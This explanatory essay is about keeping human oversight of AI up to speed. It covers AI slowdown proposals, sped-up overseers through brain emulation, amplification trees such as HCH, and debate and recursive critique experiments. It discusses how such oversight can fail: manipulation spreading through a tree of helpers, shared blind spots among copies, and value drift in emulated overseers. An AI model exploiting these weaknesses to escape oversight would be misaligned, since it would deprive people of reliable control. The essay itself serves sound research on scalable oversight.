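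Support for slower development nevertheless grew during 2026. In July, staff at leading AI companies called for a slowdown (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). In a September essay, Amodei argued for slowing gains in AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Within hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

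Agreeing to slow down is easier than checking that everyone has done it. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks a deal between companies and countries could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf doubts that the companies should set the pace at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slower race could protect Anthropic's lead, even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

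Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this by calling for legislation that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The law he outlines would require independent evaluators inside AI companies and set "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their successors.

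Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It also has a new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). More than 100 staff are moving to safety work and could use some of the extra time (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

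A fixed wait has little effect now but would matter more if AI development sped up. If each round of improvement takes 90 days, adding a 14-day wait reduces the number of rounds in a year from about four to three and a half. If a round takes 14 days, the same wait halves the number from 26 to 13. Even if AI could complete a round instantly, the company could complete only about 26 a year, provided that each round needs the previous round's model. Anthropic may also lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

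OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead proposes limiting how far superintelligence can surpass people, and raising the limit as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as requiring safeguards before each step up. Such a limit depends on finding a trustworthy way to measure both the AI's abilities and the safeguards, while a fourteen-day wait is easy to verify. But a waiting period ends whether or not the reviewers have finished, so a developer that relies on one should also name the tests a model must pass before the wait can end.

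## Could human overseers be made to think faster?

People could give an AI's overseer a faster mind instead of slowing the AI. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explores this idea using a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. The room's door opens once a day, and a year passes for the people inside between openings, so they live 365 times as fast as everyone else. An oversight panel could enter on Monday with an AI agent's logs and leave on Tuesday having studied them for a year. Gwern concludes that such a room would change the world surprisingly little.

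### A year in a day

The panel has only what it brought into the chamber. If it notices in the first month that a log file is missing, it must work without it for the other eleven months. It can't ask the engineer who built the agent what a strange setting does, or find out what the agent has done since the door closed.

Research also depends on other people. Gwern points out that researchers find many of their mistakes by explaining and defending their work, and that someone working alone can easily waste months on a bad idea. Sending in a group helps, but a sealed group has no outsider to object if it settles on the wrong approach. Like-minded groups also tend to become more extreme, even in ordinary meetings.

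The chamber doesn't add years to a person's life, either. A thirty-year-old reviewer who went in every day would be seventy within six weeks.

Gwern does find some uses for the chamber. A hedge fund might pay millions to send its analysts in with a copy of the market's history, because they would finish a year's research before their competitors finished a day's. The chamber would also suit some oversight work, such as auditing a fixed piece of code. But a panel waiting for clinical trial results would gain nothing, because the patients are outside the chamber and the trial would take just as long.

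### What faster thought leaves untouched

Gwern explains this limit with Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to show how much a computing task gains when only part of it speeds up. Let p be the share of a task that is pure thought, and let s be the factor by which thought accelerates. Then:

speed-up of the whole task = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a review takes ten hours, with eight hours of thinking and two hours of waiting for test runs, so p is 0.8. An overseer who thinks five times as fast needs 1.6 hours to think but still waits two hours for the tests. The review takes 3.6 hours, about 2.8 times faster. At 365 times normal speed, the thinking takes 79 seconds and the whole review just over two hours, about 4.9 times faster. Because the tests still take two hours, faster thinking can't make this review more than five times faster.

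| Share of the task that is thought | Speed-up with thought 5 times faster | Speed-up with thought 365 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 19 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 79 |

The very high speed saves much more time than the modest one only when nearly all the work is thinking. In the ten-hour review, an overseer who already thinks 365 times faster would gain far more from a faster test machine than from thinking even faster, because halving the test time would almost halve the time the review still takes. The two-hour wait for the tests would also feel like a month to the overseer.

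Amdahl's law applies to a single review from start to finish. An overseer with a queue of cases can think about one while the tests for another are running. If the tests can run at the same time, an overseer who thinks five times faster can clear up to five times as many cases. Faster thinking would therefore help more with a backlog than with one urgent decision.

### Running the overseer on a computer

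Whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, is the closest thing to a time chamber that anyone has seriously proposed building. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which may only reproduce the behaviour. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably generate a made-up answer, whereas a true emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

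An emulation would escape several of the chamber's limits. It could stay in contact with the outside world, although at 365 times normal speed a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. While waiting, it could switch to another case or slow itself down. It would run on ordinary electricity, so nobody would have to pack a year's provisions. People could also modify it in ways they can't modify a living brain.

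An emulation also wouldn't age, which Gwern considers a major difference. A person can't spare decades to collect doctorates, but an emulation could. Such long study would help overseers who lack expertise, since half an hour with a search engine did little to help non-experts answer the GPQA science questions. At five times normal speed, an emulation could complete six years of training in a little over fourteen months.

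*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a dialogue that makes the case for using emulations in AI safety. It discusses a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who takes part along with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart. The organiser argues that people usually hope either to slow AI down or to make safety researchers more productive, whereas emulation would let them run the researchers faster. An emulated person might also be more likely than a language model to have human values.

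Sandberg adds that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise when one has gone badly wrong. An overseer who became vain or frightened would probably show it in familiar ways. This argument fails if the emulation only resembles a person and works differently internally. Sandberg thinks researchers could test for this by checking whether its responses have the same causes as a living brain's.

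Davidad thought his plan might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. In the dialogue he estimates the cost of one method, which expands brain tissue elevenfold in every direction so that light microscopes can see the connections. The expanded tissue would fill 1.9 cubic metres. Scanning it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. An X-ray method might need only $3 billion of equipment, but it would be hard to use it to tell apart the proteins that govern how each neuron responds. Davidad was about 70 per cent confident that these proteins would be an obstacle.

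The dialogue also raises the possibility that the first emulations would resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new lasting memories after brain surgery. This would happen if the software left out how connections between neurons change with experience. Such an overseer would forget the beginning of a long log before reaching the end. Running it faster would not help, because it could never build up more than a few minutes of thought.

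### How fast, how expensive and how soon

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the LessWrong forum, argues that emulations would be too slow and expensive to help much, and would probably arrive too late. The memo bases its speed estimate on the need to update every neuron once per 100 microseconds of brain time. All the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next, so an emulation running at N times real speed has 100/N microseconds per step.

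The memo assumes 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, each handling about 4.3 million neurons and taking roughly 11 microseconds to compute a step. At five times real speed, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the computing alone. Matching the chamber's 365-fold speed would require finishing each step in 0.27 microseconds, less than a message takes to cross the network and back. The table above therefore lists five times real speed as the realistic figure for these chips, though better hardware could raise the limit.

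The number of chips depends mainly on memory. The memo's author estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. The estimate may be too low. The memo puts the data on the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, at 3 to 5 petabytes, which without compression would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The author notes that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the detailed calculations.

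Other estimates are similar in scale. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible model neurons would need 20,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues think a moderately detailed emulation would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they described it. That emulation would still leave out long-term changes in synapses, so it couldn't form new memories.

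The Anthropic engineers' agents wrote so much each week that one engineer's share would take a person 424 hours to read. An emulation running at five times normal speed could read it in 85 hours. At $40,000 an hour, the middle of the memo's range, this would cost $3.4 million a week. Eleven people could do the same reading in a normal working week for about $85,000, at the memo's rate of $200 an hour for a senior professional. The emulation would have read everything itself, so it might notice a connection between two files that eleven separate readers would miss.

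Nobody has come close to building a sped-up emulation of a human brain. In the largest attempt, which Schons describes, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Running five times faster than a living brain would require making the simulation 600 times faster. The researchers also had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse scan, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

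The main obstacle to brain emulation is a shortage of biological data, which faster chips wouldn't solve, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Scientists haven't recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, they have recorded roughly half at once.

Work on copying brains progressed in 2026 but remains far from human scale. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes Eon Systems' copy of a fruit fly's brain, which can walk and groom in a simulated body. The copy has 139,255 neurons and, like the amnesia patient H.M., can't form new memories. In November, Stanford announced a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build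 digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he thinks it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also puts it a few decades away. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, without any one person's memories or personality, so a company couldn't start by emulating its most trusted reviewer.

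The memo predicts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, so AI would most likely arrive before brain emulations. It could then help to build them, but the memo still estimates that the work would take about a year or more, and six months at the very best. Amdahl's law applies here too, because faster thinking doesn't make neurons grow faster. Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, researchers would have to test the method on mice, and preparing a human brain for scanning takes weeks.

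Emulations would therefore matter most if governments halted AI development for long enough to build them. But a halt that long would already give ordinary overseers years of extra time.

Trying to build emulations could also widen the speed gap. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very useful, but that partial progress is much more likely and would mostly help people build more capable AI. A commenter on the post replies that some projects to map the brain's wiring would still do more good than harm. An organisation that wants emulated overseers would have to weigh a distant benefit against the risk of speeding up the systems those overseers are meant to oversee.

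### Would it remain the same judge?

At 365 times normal speed, an emulated overseer would live through a century in a hundred days. Nobody knows what several centuries of experience would do to a person, since the longest documented human life lasted 122 years. People's opinions and temperaments change over decades. After three hundred years of studying AI, an overseer might reach conclusions that nobody outside could follow, and the people who had appointed it would struggle to tell whether it had become wiser or just strange. At the more realistic fivefold speed, a century would take twenty years, which would give the people outside longer to notice a change.

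Faults in the emulation could change its judgement much sooner. Scientists understand fairly well how neurons signal to one another over milliseconds, but they know much less about how the connections change over hours and weeks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* cites the effects of drugs to show how sensitive these slower processes are. Some antidepressants alter people's emotional responses, and benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might seem normal at first and then gradually develop a different personality. According to the memo, it could turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

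An interview on the first day would miss a fault that takes months to appear. Testing the overseer for one subjective year would take 73 days at five times normal speed. Researchers also couldn't compare the overseer with the original person, because current scanning methods destroy the brain.

Even a small risk adds up over a long life. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each subjective year that the overseer's values go badly wrong without anyone noticing. The chance that those values are still sound is 90 per cent after ten years, 37 per cent after a hundred and 5 per cent after three hundred. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but people who want to give an overseer centuries to think would need the real figure to be far lower.

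Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses how people might make emulations reliable. An organisation could save an emulation and test copies of it in many situations, including staged chances to betray their employer. If the copies behaved well, the organisation could use new copies of that saved version for real work, replacing them before their values had time to drift. It would then need to trust the original person much less, because it would know how copies of this version had behaved.

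Such tests would work best if the copies couldn't tell them from real work, but an experienced AI overseer would be unusually good at spotting a test. Restoring the saved version also erases whatever the overseer has learned since. If the organisation restores it after every subjective month, no overseer gets more than a month to think about a problem, though it can learn from its predecessors' notes. Frequent resets protect against drift, but they also prevent much of the long deliberation the emulation was meant to provide.

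Copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots, so agreement among a hundred of them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred different people. Shulman warned that closely related copies might act as a single "superorganism", whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but they could also override everyone else's values, so an oversight body made up of copies would itself need oversight.

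### What people would owe an emulated overseer

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Emulated overseers bring these aims into conflict. The main reason to trust an emulated overseer is that it thinks and feels like a person, but if it does, testing it with staged betrayals and erasing its memories would mean treating it in ways most people would consider wrong for a person.

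Someone could volunteer before the scan, but they would be agreeing to a procedure that destroys their brain, and the emulation that woke up might change its mind. An employer could let it resign, but people might then lose their overseer halfway through a case. If the employer refused, people would be relying for protection on an overseer held against its will.

Loneliness would be another problem. At 365 times normal speed, a one-minute wait for a friend's answer would feel like six hours. At five times normal speed, it would feel like five minutes, which is tolerable in letters but painful in conversation. Other emulations running at the same speed could provide company, but each would cost another $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

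Fiction has explored worse possibilities, such as companies exploiting uploaded people as cheap labour in the animated series *Pantheon*. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin (2026) thinks there will probably never be much economic demand for simulated brains, because AI already does many of the jobs they do in such stories, including writing software and translating. Low demand would make mass exploitation less likely, but it would also give companies little reason to pay for the technology. The remaining demand would be for jobs that specifically need a human mind, and overseeing AI is one of the few candidates.

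Someone who doubts that emulations would be conscious can dismiss these objections, but then has less reason to expect an emulation to care about people. An emulation without feelings might still reproduce a trustworthy person's judgements. However, nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so an organisation would have to decide how to treat its overseer without knowing whether it was conscious.

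### What drugs and implants offer now

No existing drug makes a person think several times faster. Gwern mentions modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness that some people take to skip a night's sleep. This frees up about eight hours, but it doesn't increase how much thinking a person can do per hour.

In a 2017 trial, Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, the stimulant methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before timed games against a computer. Players who took modafinil or methylphenidate spent longer on their moves. The drugs made no clear difference to the results across all the games, and players did better on them only when the researchers excluded games lost by running out of time. For an overseer with a deadline, a drug that encourages slower thinking could slightly widen the speed gap.

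Brain-computer interfaces speed up communication for people who can't use their hands. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 three people with quadriplegia had a Neuralink implant, with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. They could move a cursor by thought, at up to 8 bits per second. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that faster interfaces might arrive long before emulations and could also help with AI safety.

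An overseer who can already use a keyboard rarely spends much of the time sending the decision. Approving or rejecting an action takes a single bit, so at 8 bits per second an overseer could in principle send eight verdicts every second, but would still need just as long to decide on each one.

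## Can many short judgements replace one long deliberation?

An organisation could get 185 hours of thinking in an afternoon by asking 1,111 people to think for ten minutes each, though no single overseer could do that much. Amplification means combining many limited human judgements, or AI imitations of them, to build a stronger judge. A decision could then draw on weeks of thought without taking weeks, as long as people can split the question into ten-minute pieces.

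### A tree of ten-minute judges

Suppose an AI has redesigned a city's bus network and the council must vote on the plan this afternoon. An official with ten minutes can't judge the whole plan, but can ask ten helpers narrower questions, such as what it would cost and which neighbourhoods would lose out. Each helper also has ten minutes and can ask ten more people for help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) splits up a transit plan in much the same way.

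With three levels of helpers below the official, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 people. Everyone on the same level works at the same time, so the longest chain from top to bottom has only four people.

| Levels of helpers | People | Total thinking | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 11 | 1.8 hours | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 111 | 18.5 hours | 30 minutes |
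| 3 | 1,111 | 185 hours | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 11,111 | 1,852 hours | 50 minutes |

A fourth level would provide nearly a working year of thought for ten more minutes on the clock.

These times assume that everyone asks all ten questions at once. But people often don't know what to ask next until they have heard the previous answer. If everyone asks five questions, waits, and then asks five more, the three-level tree takes two and a half hours instead of 40 minutes. If every question depends on the answer to the one before, the tree takes the full 185 hours and saves no time.

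The ten minutes also have to cover reading the question, writing subquestions and making sense of the answers. If these tasks take half of everyone's time, fewer than 93 hours are left for thinking about the buses.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and 100 assistants, each a copy of that person with 15 minutes of subjective time. The copies run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The assistants add 25 hours of thinking, and giving each of them another 100 assistants would add 2,500 more hours.

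HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", takes the idea to its limit. Paul Christiano defined it in 2016 by imagining a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

Nobody can build an infinite tree of perfect copies. Christiano meant HCH as a precise ideal that developers could try to approximate, for instance by replacing the copies with a program's predictions of what a person would say. Such a system can't be more capable than the program that makes the predictions.

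### Training an AI to replace the helpers

No council will hire 1,110 helpers for every decision. Iterated distillation and amplification is a way of training an AI to do their work. Amplification combines a person with several copies of the AI, and distillation trains the AI to give the combined team's answer by itself. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the AI X, and run four processes side by side:

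1. H receives a question, puts several subquestions to X, and uses X's replies to work out an answer.
2. Another model, H′, studies records of these sessions and learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies.
3. H′ and X together answer a large number of new questions.
4. X trains on those questions and answers, and learns to give the final answer without splitting the question.

At first X's replies are random, so H can answer only questions a person can manage alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help on slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. If the imitation were perfect, after three more rounds a single reply from X could replace the work of all 1,111 people.

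*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person and a model M working together, and describes repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). It also describes a safeguard in which Amp(M) inspects M as it changes. The person and the model together should judge better than the model alone, so each version of M has an overseer slightly stronger than itself.

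Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five artificial tasks. One was like working out where a card ends up after 60 repetitions of the same shuffle. This task is easy to split, because X can find where the card is after 30 shuffles and then where a card in that position would be after 30 more. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although it was always less accurate than the team it was imitating.

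Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these tests provide no evidence that people can split up real problems, because a hand-written program did the splitting. But they give reasons to expect coordinating copies of X to be easier than running a company. The copies have no rival careers, and ten of them only have to do slightly better than one for X to have something to learn. If a task can't be divided into parallel parts, the copies can work one after another. Producing 1,111 replies this way would take people 185 hours, but an AI that took ten seconds per reply would need about three hours.

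### Is a tree equivalent to one person thinking for a long time?

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Others have described it as equivalent to a human thinking for a very long time, but people disagree about whether it is.

Supporters give the example of choosing where to buy a house. A buyer with enough years could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare their safety, prices and parks. Many copies of the buyer could instead divide up the visits and pass their scores upwards until one copy chose between the finalists. This tree of copies works for house-hunting because a copy can count the parks in one neighbourhood without knowing anything about the others.

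Christiano and other supporters concede that they only hope many short judgements are equivalent to one long deliberation, and that the structure of HCH doesn't guarantee it. One supporter argues that safety requires only the weaker claim that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. The comparison is also vague, because a lone thinker's values might drift over 10,000 years, while the values of people who each work for ten minutes have no time to drift.

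Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objects that some ideas may take too long to understand in any short working life. He imagines agents who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stop for good. He doubts that any number of them could invent an advanced way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, because none would live long enough to understand it. They might do so by blindly following rules, like the poodles that Bostrom imagined running the program of a genius. But then their good intentions would be no protection, since none could tell whether the system was using the method for good or ill.

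Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He hopes to make the system more capable without introducing any process that works against the people in it. He thinks he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how far people can divide up thinking, a question that experiments could help settle.

Christiano also accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He considers that good enough because he expects people to reach adequate answers eventually. The chimpanzee argument counts equally against this expectation whether one person or a tree of people does the thinking.

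### What people can't pass on

Someone who spent a month studying the bus plan might sense that a timetable was wrong before they could explain why. A helper who took over would inherit their notes without that instinct. If long deliberation changes a person's brain in ways they can't observe or describe, no system of written questions and answers can fully reproduce that deliberation.

Teams can also struggle when each member understands only one part of a problem. One engineer who has designed complex devices argues that ten people can do better than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other and end up understanding much of the same material. The best fix for a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, which the laser specialist might never consider. The engineer expects that replacing the ten with a hundred people, each working a tenth of the time, would wreck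 the project.

The person at the top must also ask the right questions. If the official forgets about wheelchair access, the other 1,110 people may never mention it. The researcher John Wentworth argues that good ways of splitting problems are scarce, and that this is partly why large organisations work so badly even when their staff mean well. He adds that people who can't tell an expert from a fraud can't solve that problem by delegating the choice, because they would have to judge the delegate too.

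Defenders of HCH reply that a careful person could use more than 99 per cent of the tree for checking, for instance by sending the whole question to rival teams who criticise one another. Someone would then be more likely to notice a forgotten issue, but less than 1 per cent of the work would go to answering the question. That would be much less of a problem for an unlimited tree than for a council with only an afternoon.

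A bad idea can also spread through a tree of helpers. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers the risk that a misleading argument or a threat could turn one helper against the task, and that this helper could pass it on. If each of 1,111 people had a one in a thousand chance of being turned, the chance of this happening to at least one of them would be 67 per cent.

Christiano proposes to defend against manipulation by restricting what any helper can read. He has speculated that a set of about 100 million possible messages would be safe, roughly as many as ten words of ordinary English allow. This limit would exclude long manipulative arguments, but also much of the context that people rely on. For example, a translator who saw only fragments of a sentence would lose the feel for how it reads as a whole.

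### Forty problems in ten-minute turns

Ought ran a programming relay to test how well people could pass on unfinished work. In it, 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical puzzles like those on the website Project Euler, which people usually solve by writing a short program. Each programmer had ten minutes with a puzzle and a shared document of earlier programmers' notes and code before someone else took over.

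The players solved four of the 40 problems in 48 hours of combined work, or 12 hours per problem solved. The total time is equivalent to 288 full turns, about seven for each of the 40 problems.

One such puzzle was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. The programmer who proposed the game didn't expect to get far on it alone in ten minutes, but he was 75 per cent confident that he could solve it in five hours. The relay took 12 hours per solution, but that figure includes all the time spent on the 36 unsolved problems, some of which may just have needed more turns. The five hours is also one person's guess about one problem, and Ought warned that its own comparison of relay times with estimated solo times was not rigorous.

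In one chain, 41 players had ten minutes each, almost seven hours in total, and none of them fixed a one-line bug. Ten minutes leaves little time to recheck code that earlier players seem to have accepted. Someone working alone for seven hours might have grown suspicious of that code after several failed attempts to get the program working.

One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending a whole turn reading it. That participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Another reportedly said the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually someone would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If so, splitting up the work contributed little to those solutions.

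Ought also warned that a relay differs from a tree. A relay player inherits the entire problem, while a helper in a tree answers one narrow question for the person who asked it. Relay players couldn't delegate, and they worked one after another, so the method saved no clock time. The relay is therefore stronger evidence about the drawbacks of handing over unfinished work than about HCH. But a tree also needs people to find self-contained pieces of the problem, which the relay players often failed to do.

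### Judging a film review in pieces

A second experiment, by Ought (2020), was structured more like a tree. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to undermine it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The system accepted the claim only if every step passed.

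| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 0 |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 2 |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 69% | 42% | 1 |

Splitting up the argument seems to have helped a little, but the result depends on the cut-off for a valid step, which Ought chose after seeing the data and set differently for each row. With other cut-offs, accuracy for the most finely split arguments ranged from 55 to 67 per cent. Ought also couldn't show that these arguments worked better than the simpler ones.

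Ought used short texts so that somebody would know the right answer, although the method is meant for material too long for one person to read. The expert recognised the true claims by reading each 5,000-character review, which takes three or four minutes. Despite using an average of 32 judgements per review, the finely split version missed more than half of those claims, and much of what the expert knew never reached the judges.

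In one case, quotations from a film review described the film's activists as "kids" and "brats", which supported a false claim that they were high-school students. Other parts of the review showed they were older, but those clues were too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

### Critiques of critiques

In more recent experiments, each person judges a complete piece of work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice exam questions. A critic then read two people's answers and reasoning before choosing an answer. A second-level critic read those answers and two critiques of them, and a third-level critic also read two second-level critiques.

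| Method | Mathematics | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 66.3% | 49.1% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Second-level critique | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 67.2% |
| Majority vote of seven answers | 85.9% | 57.0% |

A third-level critique involves seven people, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven separate answers. Critics did better than the vote on both subjects, which suggests they learned from one another's reasoning. They also had an easier starting point than Ought's relay players, because they received two finished attempts instead of one unfinished one.

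For the mathematics questions, the seven people spent a total of about 104 minutes per question, and the longest chain took 59 minutes. To test whether this matches one long deliberation, researchers would have to give one person 104 minutes alone with the same question. Wen and colleagues limited everyone to 20 minutes, so their experiment didn't test this.

The gains were weaker when people judged an AI's work. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44 per cent alone and 69 per cent when they critiqued answers from Qwen2.5-72B, an AI model that scored 63 per cent. They scored 70 per cent when they judged the model's critiques of its own answers, but adding another level of AI criticism gave them more to read and reduced their score to 66 per cent.

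### Debate

Debate is a related way to save a judge's time. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. If each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case, the judge can follow that one dispute and ignore the rest. In the bus example, the judge might follow one chain of four questions instead of all 1,111.

Christiano has played a version in which the debaters disagree about a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears with a simpler claim about lines and angles. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believes an honest debater can win this game quite easily, but most policy disputes can't be settled by checking one small fact.

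Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics with 507 human judges across five experiments. The debaters were two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Each spoke three times, in no more than 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

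Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after they read a debate of at most 600 words, which took two or three minutes. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't clearly change (51 per cent before, 49 per cent after). Having an opponent seems to help, at least for people who start out misinformed. But 42 per cent of judgements were still wrong after the debate, and the experiment didn't test what people could have learned from an afternoon of research.

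*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3 per cent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested other ways of helping human judges and found it hard to do better than simply showing them the output of an AI that is usually right.

Debate may also help less as the AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Engels and colleagues with four kinds of oversight game. When the opponent was stronger by a fixed amount, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the opponent grew stronger.

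None of these experiments compared a set of short judgements with one person's long deliberation on the same question. Researchers could do this by giving some specialists a week each with a difficult plan and giving the same plan to a tree of helpers who each work for ten minutes. They couldn't do it for a question that would take a person centuries, so they would have to trust that a method that worked on week-long questions would keep working. Even predicting people's judgements after a few minutes from their faster ones has proved difficult.

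### A thousand copies of one mistake

A large tree can go wrong in many places. Suppose the official's answer depends on all 1,000 people on the bottom level being right, and each is right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all 1,000 answers are right is about 0.004 per cent. If three people answer each question independently and the majority decides, the chance rises to 74 per cent. With five people, it reaches 99 per cent.

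Voting works this well only if the voters make different mistakes, and copies of one judge tend to make the same ones. Suppose each copy has an 80 per cent chance of being right on 70 per cent of questions, but a shared misconception reduces that chance to 20 per cent on the other 30 per cent. A single copy is then right 62 per cent of the time. The table compares a majority vote of these copies with a majority vote of unrelated judges who are also right 62 per cent of the time.

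| Number of judges | Unrelated judges | Copies of one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% |

Going from 11 copies to 101 improves accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It can still make the official much more confident, because on almost every question about 80 of the 101 copies will agree. The majority is just as large when the copies share a misconception as when they are right, so its size is not evidence that the answer is correct.

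Carro and colleagues found that adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy. With human judges, weighted voting worked better. Groups of people were 46 per cent accurate before a debate and 65 per cent accurate after it. On panels without diverse members, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. On diverse panels the pattern reversed.

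Different people can share mistakes too, if they all see the same narrow piece of a problem. Under one of Ought's cut-offs, its judges accepted nine false claims about film reviews. In eight cases, they failed to notice that important evidence was missing. More judges looking at the same quotations would probably have missed the gap too.

An organisation can reduce this risk by using different people or AI models from different developers, and by giving some of them the original documents. It can also have two people break the question into parts independently. If only one official asks about wheelchair access to the new buses, the council has found a gap in the other's questions that a thousand copies answering them could have missed.
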